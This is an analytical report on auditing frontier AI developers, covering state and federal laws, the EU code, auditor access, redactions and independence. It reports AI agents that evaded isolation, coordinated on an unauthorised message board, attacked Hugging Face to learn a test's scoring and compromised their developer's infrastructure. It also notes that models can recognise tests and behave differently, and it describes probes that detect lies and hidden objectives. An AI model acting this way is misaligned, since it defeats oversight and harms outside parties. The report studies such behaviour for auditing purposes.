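The auditor must receive all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. For example, a company might publish only that its model stayed below the limit on a biological-weapons test, but the auditor could read the redacted scores. The Act does not expressly mention interviews with staff or direct use of the model, so an auditor and a developer could disagree about whether "materials" includes access to the model or only documents.

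In return, the developer may impose security protocols to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove materials, require the auditor to read them on its premises, and demand confidentiality. These precautions make sense for a document that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards. They would seriously hinder the audit if a company applied them to every record, because an auditor who can't copy a log or take notes will struggle to compare it with another log the next day.

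### What the audit report contains

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. If there were material deviations, the auditor must describe each one, explain why it occurred and include any recommendations for improvement. Deciding what counts as substantial compliance or a material deviation takes judgement. Skipping a test would almost certainly be a material deviation, while finishing one two days late probably would not. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a test that the company ran on an earlier version of the model.

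The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them real authority. This assessment may be more informative than the finding on compliance itself. For example, an auditor could find that the company completed every promised test, but that the safety manager had no power to delay a release after a bad result.

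The report must also list the people who took part in the audit, any conflicts of interest they had and the procedures for managing them, the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. These details let readers see whether the audit relied on test logs or company presentations.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a redacted copy online, along with a short summary of the auditor's findings. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Even if these offices ask to see the report, the Act entitles them only to a version "with redactions". But another clause exempts any unredacted report they hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected the offices to obtain some. The developer must keep the unredacted report for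 as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

A critical report carries no automatic penalty. The Illinois General Assembly set fines for failing to have an audit and for failing to follow the framework. A report of serious deviations from the framework could help the attorney general prove the second violation.

### Why a developer can pass with a weak framework

The Illinois Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous. The Act does not set those thresholds, so the audit is mainly procedural.

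The developer in the earlier example promises to test whether each new model helps untrained people make a biological weapon. If it skips the test, it fails the audit, even if the model is harmless.

Suppose another developer runs the same test carefully and finds that its model doubles the success rate of untrained people, from 10% to 20%. Its framework forbids release only if the rate exceeds 30%. The company releases the model and may pass its audit, because it did everything it had promised. If it had set the limit at 15%, releasing the same model would have been a violation. An auditor conducting a substantive audit would have to judge whether 30% was a defensible limit and whether the company's other safeguards offset the danger.

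Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois bill, acknowledges this gap. He told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, have the evaluator confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world." He called the law a huge step forward but wants outsiders to judge how risky models are and whether they are ready for release.

Procedural audits therefore add to the incentive to promise less. The Act counters this mainly by requiring companies to publish their frameworks. Anyone can read a company's limit on its website and compare it with its competitors' limits, and a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. Whether publication puts pressure on a company depends on how specific its framework is.

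According to *AI Audits*, two earlier bills from 2025, Illinois's HB 3506 and Michigan's HB 4668, would have required auditors to point out any part of a safety protocol that was too unclear for them to tell whether the developer had complied. SB 315 has no such requirement. It lets auditors recommend clearer wording only where there is a material deviation, and vague promises make deviations hard to find.

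The ban on false statements gives an auditor checking compliance with section 10 reason to ask whether a company's public claims about risk are true, such as a claim that its model poses little catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor would need to examine the evidence for the claim.

Procedural audits have the advantage of depending less on the auditor's judgment. Two competent auditors who examine the same records will usually agree on whether a test took place, but they may disagree widely on whether a 20% success rate is acceptable. TechNet's complaint about subjective decisions therefore applies much more strongly to substantive audits than to most of what Illinois requires.

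### Outside testing under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms from such models. As *AI Audits* explains, the Act requires periodic outside audits for certain high-risk uses of AI, such as those that need formal product certification, but has no general audit requirement for developers of general-purpose models.

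The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. By September 2025 the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to Transformer, Meta was the only frontier company that did not sign.

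Signatories to the Code commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test a new model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators need suitable access, information and time, and the Code indicates that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. That is enough time to run many prepared tests, but it leaves little time to design a new one if the model behaves unexpectedly. Illinois sets no minimum period for its audits.

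The Code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it can show that its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full assessment. The second is when it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it releases developers from outside testing where expertise is hardest to find.

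Each signatory also gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model. According to *AI Audits*, the report should include any available results from external evaluators and independent security reviews, or explain why there are none.

In the biological-weapons example, a European evaluator could find that the model doubles the success rate of untrained people, whatever limit the developer had set. Regulators could use that finding to judge the risk itself. But unlike the Illinois auditor, the evaluator has no general duty to check whether the company kept its promises.

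### The proposed federal FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July 2026. The bill combines a procedural audit for large developers with a substantive assessment for the very largest.

The bill's procedural audit provisions copy much of Illinois's wording, including the rules on competence, payment, security protocols and publication within 30 days. The audit covers only compliance with the developer's framework, whereas Illinois's covers all of section 10. The bill's access rule is broader than Illinois's because it expressly gives auditors "timely access" to records, personnel and systems as well as materials. A developer that publishes a redacted document would have to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

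Very large developers would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. To get a licence, the organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. It then assesses whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, for models used internally as well as released ones. At least every six months, it must send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so that the developer cannot soften the findings before the government sees them.

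| | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Voluntary code | Proposed | Proposed |
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Signatories with the most capable models | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
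| Main question | Did the developer follow section 10, including its framework? | What risks does the model pose? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are its precautions adequate? |
| Frequency | Yearly | For new models, with exceptions | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Type | Mainly procedural | Evaluation | Procedural | Substantive |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 14 days after a bad assessment to tell the verification organisation how it will respond to the recommendations. The organisation has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate. If the organisation concludes that new information invalidates a favourable finding, it must issue a supplementary report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to stop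 working on the model or using it. Illinois's annual audits have no comparable mechanism for a danger that emerges between reports.

Verification organisations would have a strong reason to be thorough, because they could lose their licence if a model they had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This resembles the scheme in Bova and colleagues' model, where the government takes back a regulator's payment after a missed violation. However, the bill would protect licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so their thoroughness would depend mainly on the fear of losing their licence.

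The requirement might take a long time to begin. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would not have to hire a verification organisation until a year after the first suitable one received its licence. If no organisation qualified, the requirement would never take effect.

The hardest problem is the definition of "adequate". Under the bill, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. One natural way to apply this is to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by its cost. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $300 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 2%, which makes the expected loss $200 billion, but fails if the chance is 4%, which makes it $400 billion. Auditors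 have no test that can reliably distinguish a 2% chance from a 4% one.

The standard also permits more danger as a model becomes more useful. At a 4% chance of catastrophe, the same model would pass if its expected benefits rose to $500 billion, even though the people at risk would be no safer. A verification organisation would therefore need to estimate a model's economic value as well as its dangers, and the developer would have an incentive to overstate that value.

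## How much must auditors see, and what may they publish?

The access rules in Illinois's law and the proposed FRONTIER Act do not specify which logs to open, whether an engineer may talk to the auditor in private, or who decides what to cut from the report. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to settle these details in private agreements with outside evaluators. The agreements are voluntary, but compulsory audits would raise the same disputes.

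### Kinds of access

An auditor with the least access can only type questions into a model and read its answers, as a customer would. This *black-box* access is enough to discover that a model gives usable instructions for a weapon. It gives weaker evidence that a model is safe, because some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

An auditor with deeper access can examine how the model reached its answer. A language model passes a question through many layers of calculation before it produces a probability for each possible next word. The intermediate results, called *activations*, can reveal deception that is not visible in the answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an experiment in which one team of auditors had a model's internal parameters and training data, while another could only send it questions.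 The first team uncovered the model's hidden objective, and the second did not.

None of this shows how the company behaved, so the auditor also needs documents and logs, such as test results, security records and minutes of the meeting that approved a release. Interviews fill gaps in the records and help the auditor work out which records to ask for. An *embedded evaluator* has the deepest access. This person works inside the company during development, with nearly the same access as an employee, and can raise a problem while there is still time to delay a release.

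In the earlier biological-weapons example, an interview might reveal the alarming first run that nobody recorded. An embedded evaluator in the office that week might have seen it.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An audit's level depends on how much the auditor examines and how much they must take on trust.

| Level | Basis of the audit | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
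|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | All relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | The same with more confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
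| AAL-4 | The broadest examination, with the fewest assumptions | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company says it keeps its most capable unreleased model away from most staff. At AAL-1 the auditor might report this as the company's statement. At AAL-2 the auditor would compare the claim with access records and ask employees whether it was true. At AAL-4 the auditor would also need to know that the records were complete and that no copy of the model existed elsewhere. Nobody can yet establish this reliably inside a company with very large computing facilities.

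Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see a company's models, training processes, allocation of computing power and governance records, with more access for higher assurance levels. They also want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. Otherwise, an Illinois-style annual audit could certify a company in March and still stand in May, after its main model had changed. They ask the leading companies to run early pilots of AAL-3 audits and, later, AAL-4 audits. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes this kind of auditing.

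### How much deeper access helps

Developers resist giving access to the inside of a model, so it matters how much an auditor gains from it. Goyal and colleagues measured this in three simulated audits. In each, the auditor was a small neural network, called a *probe*, trained on examples whose correct answers the researchers already knew. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe (which stood for the auditor's computing power), and how many of the model's layers the probe could read, starting at the output and working inwards. For each combination, they kept the best score among the probe designs they tried.

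| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Size of the probe (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and computing power |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Model access, especially to the early layers |
| Detect lies | 4 large language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | The first step into the hidden layers |

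The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approves 62% of applicants in one group and 50% in the other, the gap is 12 percentage points. Because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, an auditor mostly needs more outputs to estimate it accurately. If the auditor simply averages the answers, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so going from 4 queries to 100 cuts the error to a fifth.

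In the manipulation task, the probe classified whether the response a developer reported was the model's real response to a query or its response to some other input. Model access was decisive here, and the layers nearest the input helped most, probably because they still closely reflect that input. A developer that refused such access could not make up for it by offering the auditor a few thousand extra queries.

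Giving the probe access to one hidden layer improved lie detection a good deal, while more data and computing power helped modestly. But when Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, deeper access did not always improve the results, although a larger probe still did. One plausible reason is that a probe with access to more of the model is more likely to learn peculiarities of the lies in its training data.

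These experiments are too small and artificial to set a legal standard. The classifiers in the fairness task took five inputs and learned from synthetic data, and the largest language model had 72 billion parameters. The probes were trained on labelled examples, but a real auditor would have no list of a company's confirmed deceptions to train them on. A better method might score higher with the same resources, so the scores are minimums. The experiments also left out documents, logs and interviews, which Goyal and colleagues say their framework could cover.

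Still, the results suggest that the law should not set one level of model access for every audit. An auditor checking for discrimination may only need to run many queries, while one who suspects that the company is doctoring its answers needs to see inside the model. Where either method would work, a company with a real secret to protect could offer more queries or computing power instead of internal access.

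### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. It then gave access to three outside researchers, two from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail.

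*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest public example of an outside investigation into an AI incident. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

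The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already published as a model for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation would cover. The investigators could not examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their compromise of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after the period ended. They also could not assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repetition, all of which a substantive audit would need to cover.

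The auditors could not query the main model because OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it even to its own researchers. They had no direct access to the company's infrastructure but could request data from it. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The original plan allowed two days on the premises, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After the investigators pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and shared more, for a total of six days and about 1,300 transcripts. The extra time let them correct at least one basic mistake. They had taken a recurring term in the messages for a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. With the larger dataset, they could also check for completeness by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded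 that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

Computing power mattered too. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit for its analysis model from 40 million to 400 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a minute, and the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. The investigators were slow to notice errors the agents made, and they expect that others remain.

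OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to the company contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures. According to a statement at the front of the public report, OpenAI made no other redactions important to the conclusions.

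Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this concern affected some of their judgements in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Few auditors are so frank, but any evaluator who depends on an invitation has the same worry. A legal duty to admit auditors would remove much of this worry, as long as the company could not replace a critical auditor with a gentler one.

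### The September pledges and the terms that followed

In September, after details of the breach became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

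In the negotiations, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The sources are anonymous, but neither company seems to have denied wanting some control. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

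Part of the disagreement is about what "editorial control" means. A developer might have a veto over the whole report, a right to approve it, a right to remove particular facts, or only a chance to point out errors. A company that gives up its veto but keeps a broad right to redact can truthfully say that it never changes the evaluator's conclusions, while still removing the evidence readers would need to believe them.

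Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. These terms are an improvement. Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic could have entirely blocked a review that METR published five days after the announcement.

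OpenAI followed on November 16 with pilots involving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation studies a particular part of the company's work to prevent or detect misbehaviour by its models. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving the organisations deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Critics compared the pilots with Altman's promise of employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners and the work they will do, and notes that nobody forced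 OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the pilots do not provide the promised access.

One term especially relevant to whistleblowing lets Apollo's assessors speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An unapproved engineer who wanted to report that a manager had discarded a bad test result would therefore risk revealing this to OpenAI first. Two months earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three researchers in a dispute over their dealings with outsiders.

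OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak with other employees and have a process for getting a company statement about things they learn informally. A pilot may reasonably start small, but assessors will hear fewer complaints if they need the company's permission to hear them.

### METR's review of Anthropic

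METR's first large embedded assessment examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is a central safety question because a company whose models help build better models might develop them faster than it can test them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

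It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the company had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 plausible. The main published measurement, from an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

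Readers can see that range but not most of what persuaded METR to settle near the middle of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, so Anthropic kept Amodei's promise if "key findings" means conclusions, but it did not extend the promise to the evidence behind them.

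The redactions matter more here than they would in a simple compliance test. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, but nobody outside the arrangement could examine it.

The review still told the public how close Anthropic's estimate of its speed-up from AI was to a factor of two, which the company's own report had obscured. In August, the public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible.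 From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had criticised Anthropic before getting this level of access. In May, METR (2026) published its view that the same section of the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material used to review that report, including an internal review, some monitoring results, the survey questions and five passages missing from the public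 version. So a company's control over publication does not always produce a favourable review.

How much a developer redacts is a poor measure of its openness, as three of the 2026 reviews illustrate. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under the older terms.

| Review | What the outsiders saw | Developer's power over the text | What it removed |
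|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| Wijk and colleagues, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and nine researchers at OpenAI | Could redact non-public information | Some figures, and all but thirty verbatim excerpts |
| METR, November | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews at Anthropic | Could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

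The review under the strictest terms had nothing redacted, most likely because the reviewers had seen little worth hiding. Deeper access gives evaluators better grounds for their conclusions but also puts more confidential information in their drafts. A law that widens access without limiting redaction may therefore produce better-informed audits that the public can't verify.

### The developers' case for control

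Some of these secrets could save a rival months of failed experiments, such as how much computing power a developer used for a training run or which of a dozen promising methods worked. An evaluator could pass them on without stealing a document. Someone who spends eleven weeks at one company and then joins another will remember what they learned, and even an honest person may steer a new colleague away from a dead end. Reuters reports that both companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals.

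Secrecy can also serve safety. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A public report on how one company doubled its rate of progress might help its competitors do the same, the outcome many supporters of audits most want to avoid. Anthropic also points out that malicious actors could use some of the information behind its safety work.

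Evaluators' own security is also a concern, because a small nonprofit that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an attractive target and has far less money for defence than they do. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in *Update on Security at METR*. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Even ordinary query access to a model adds to the danger, because people can use it to extract training data or train a copy of the model, as Goyal and colleagues note.

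This argument justifies some redaction and strict control over who sees what, but it is a much weaker reason to leave those decisions entirely to the developer. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A fact that would help a rival may also embarrass the company, and outsiders can't tell which reason led the company to redact it.

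### Protecting secrets without hiding the findings

Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers who test their defences. AI auditors can use similar precautions. They can work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, so that files never enter the auditors' systems. A few members of the team could read the most sensitive material in a secure room under a strict confidentiality agreement and tell their colleagues only what it implies for the audit.

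These measures are better at preventing theft of files than leaks of ideas. To limit leaks of ideas, Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before people move between auditing and industry in either direction. Reuters describes two further measures under discussion. Companies might bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which would reduce leaks but require more experts, who are scarce, and make it harder to compare companies. Companies might also have employees watch the evaluators work, which would make interviews less informative because few engineers will criticise a manager in front of a colleague.

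Brundage and colleagues also propose having an AI system read material that is too sensitive to share and give the auditor only a summary. One reason for caution is that the auditor could not check the summary against the source, as the investigators in the Hugging Face investigation could when they doubted their AI agents' work and looked up the original transcripts.

The most useful device for publication is a confidential annex. The auditor writes a public report and puts the secret evidence in a separate document for the regulator, who can then judge whether each redaction protected a trade secret or merely the company's reputation. The annex has to reach the regulator intact, which Illinois's law does not guarantee for its audit reports. The annex is also another copy of the secrets that could be stolen, so the regulator would need good security.

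A regulator's annex would not help outside scientists. Cotra (2026), one of the three Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they need as much of the evidence as possible, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to simply verify. She gives three reasons for publishing it. Developers learn about one another's safety practices mainly from what they publish. Outside scientists can contribute to safety standards only if they know what companies do, and they have less to gain from speed than employees do. Published evidence also lets other experts judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepts that trade secrets will require some redactions.

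Her first reason conflicts with developers' wish to withhold information from competitors. It would help to distinguish methods that make models safer from methods that make them more capable, and to require a stronger justification for withholding the safety methods. The distinction is often unclear, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably does both. But developers could at least be required to explain what a competitor would gain from reading each deleted passage.

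When evidence must stay secret, the evaluator can still tell readers that it is missing. METR's agreement with Anthropic gave it the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used this right fully and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A law could give every auditor the same right. In the biological-weapons example, the auditor might not be allowed to publish how long the company kept training the model after the test, since that would reveal its schedule. The auditor could still state that the company tested an earlier version, that the difference between the versions was large enough to matter, and that the evidence for this is in the annex.

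## Who should audit, and who should choose and pay them?

An auditor's right to tell readers that evidence is missing does little good if the auditor is reluctant to use it. When a company chooses and pays its auditors, they have a reason to keep quiet, because the company can replace them the next year.

Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year in profit from one developer and has a 90% chance of keeping the contract each year. Its expected future profit from that developer is $9 million. If an honest but critical report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, the expected profit falls to $5 million, a loss of $4 million.

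Illinois bans auditors from having a financial interest in their clients and from charging fees that depend on the result. Neither ban removes this conflict, because the auditor owns no shares in its client and earns the same fee this year whatever it reports. The $4 million comes entirely from later contracts, and the law lets the developer choose who gets them. Only about five companies are above the state laws' thresholds, so an auditor that loses one client could lose a fifth of its market, and the other four companies would probably hear why.

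METR refuses payment, but this solves only part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors also depend on developers for access to future models.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much this conflict distorts audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor each year to visit three times, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules required auditors to hold a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the work cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

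Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They picked about half the plants at random and put them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
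- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also re-checked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of airborne particle readings at those plants as over the legal limit, but in the re-checks 59% were over it.

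| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors reported as just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle re-checks that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen or paid it. So the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

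The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new rules than under the old ones. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator ordered a disconnection or threatened closure in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants less than 50% over it.

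Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also warn that the results might fade over time, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to change its rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator has required random assignment since 2015, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that it adopted a predetermined fee. Both organisations supported the research, so they have an interest in its success.

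### What carries over to AI

The same auditor reports differently depending on who chooses and pays it. Nothing about this finding is specific to factories, so it should apply to AI too. A fixed fee would also help. If developers can pay less for an audit than a thorough one costs, auditors who do the work properly will lose contracts to those who don't.

The re-checks are much harder to copy in AI auditing. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same pipe and compare its reading with the auditor's. A second AI auditor could easily confirm that a test log exists, and could repeat a biological-weapons test if the developer had kept the exact version of the model. But no measurement can settle whether the developer's limit for that test was defensible. If an auditor wrongly calls a company's safeguards adequate, nobody may ever find out, because even a reckless company can go years without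 a catastrophe. A bonus for accuracy on such questions would reward auditors for guessing what the second team will think.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could arrange for a false entry in a developer's test records, or give the auditor a model with a hidden objective. An auditor who couldn't tell planted faults from real ones would take a risk by ignoring either.

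Random assignment would also achieve less for frontier AI developers than it did in Gujarat. More than thirty audit firms worked in that study, but only a handful of organisations could now audit a frontier developer, so a lottery might often pick the one the developer would have hired anyway. New auditors also need time to learn how a company works, and for such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. A long assignment gives auditors time to grow friendly with the staff, but the company can't end it early in response to a bad report.

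### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The same conflict has caused major failures in financial auditing, even though financial auditors have standards, licences and a century of practice. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding much of its debt in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. A partner who challenged the accounts would have risked losing both the audit fees and the fees for other work.

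Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now makes the choice instead of the managers. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require this.

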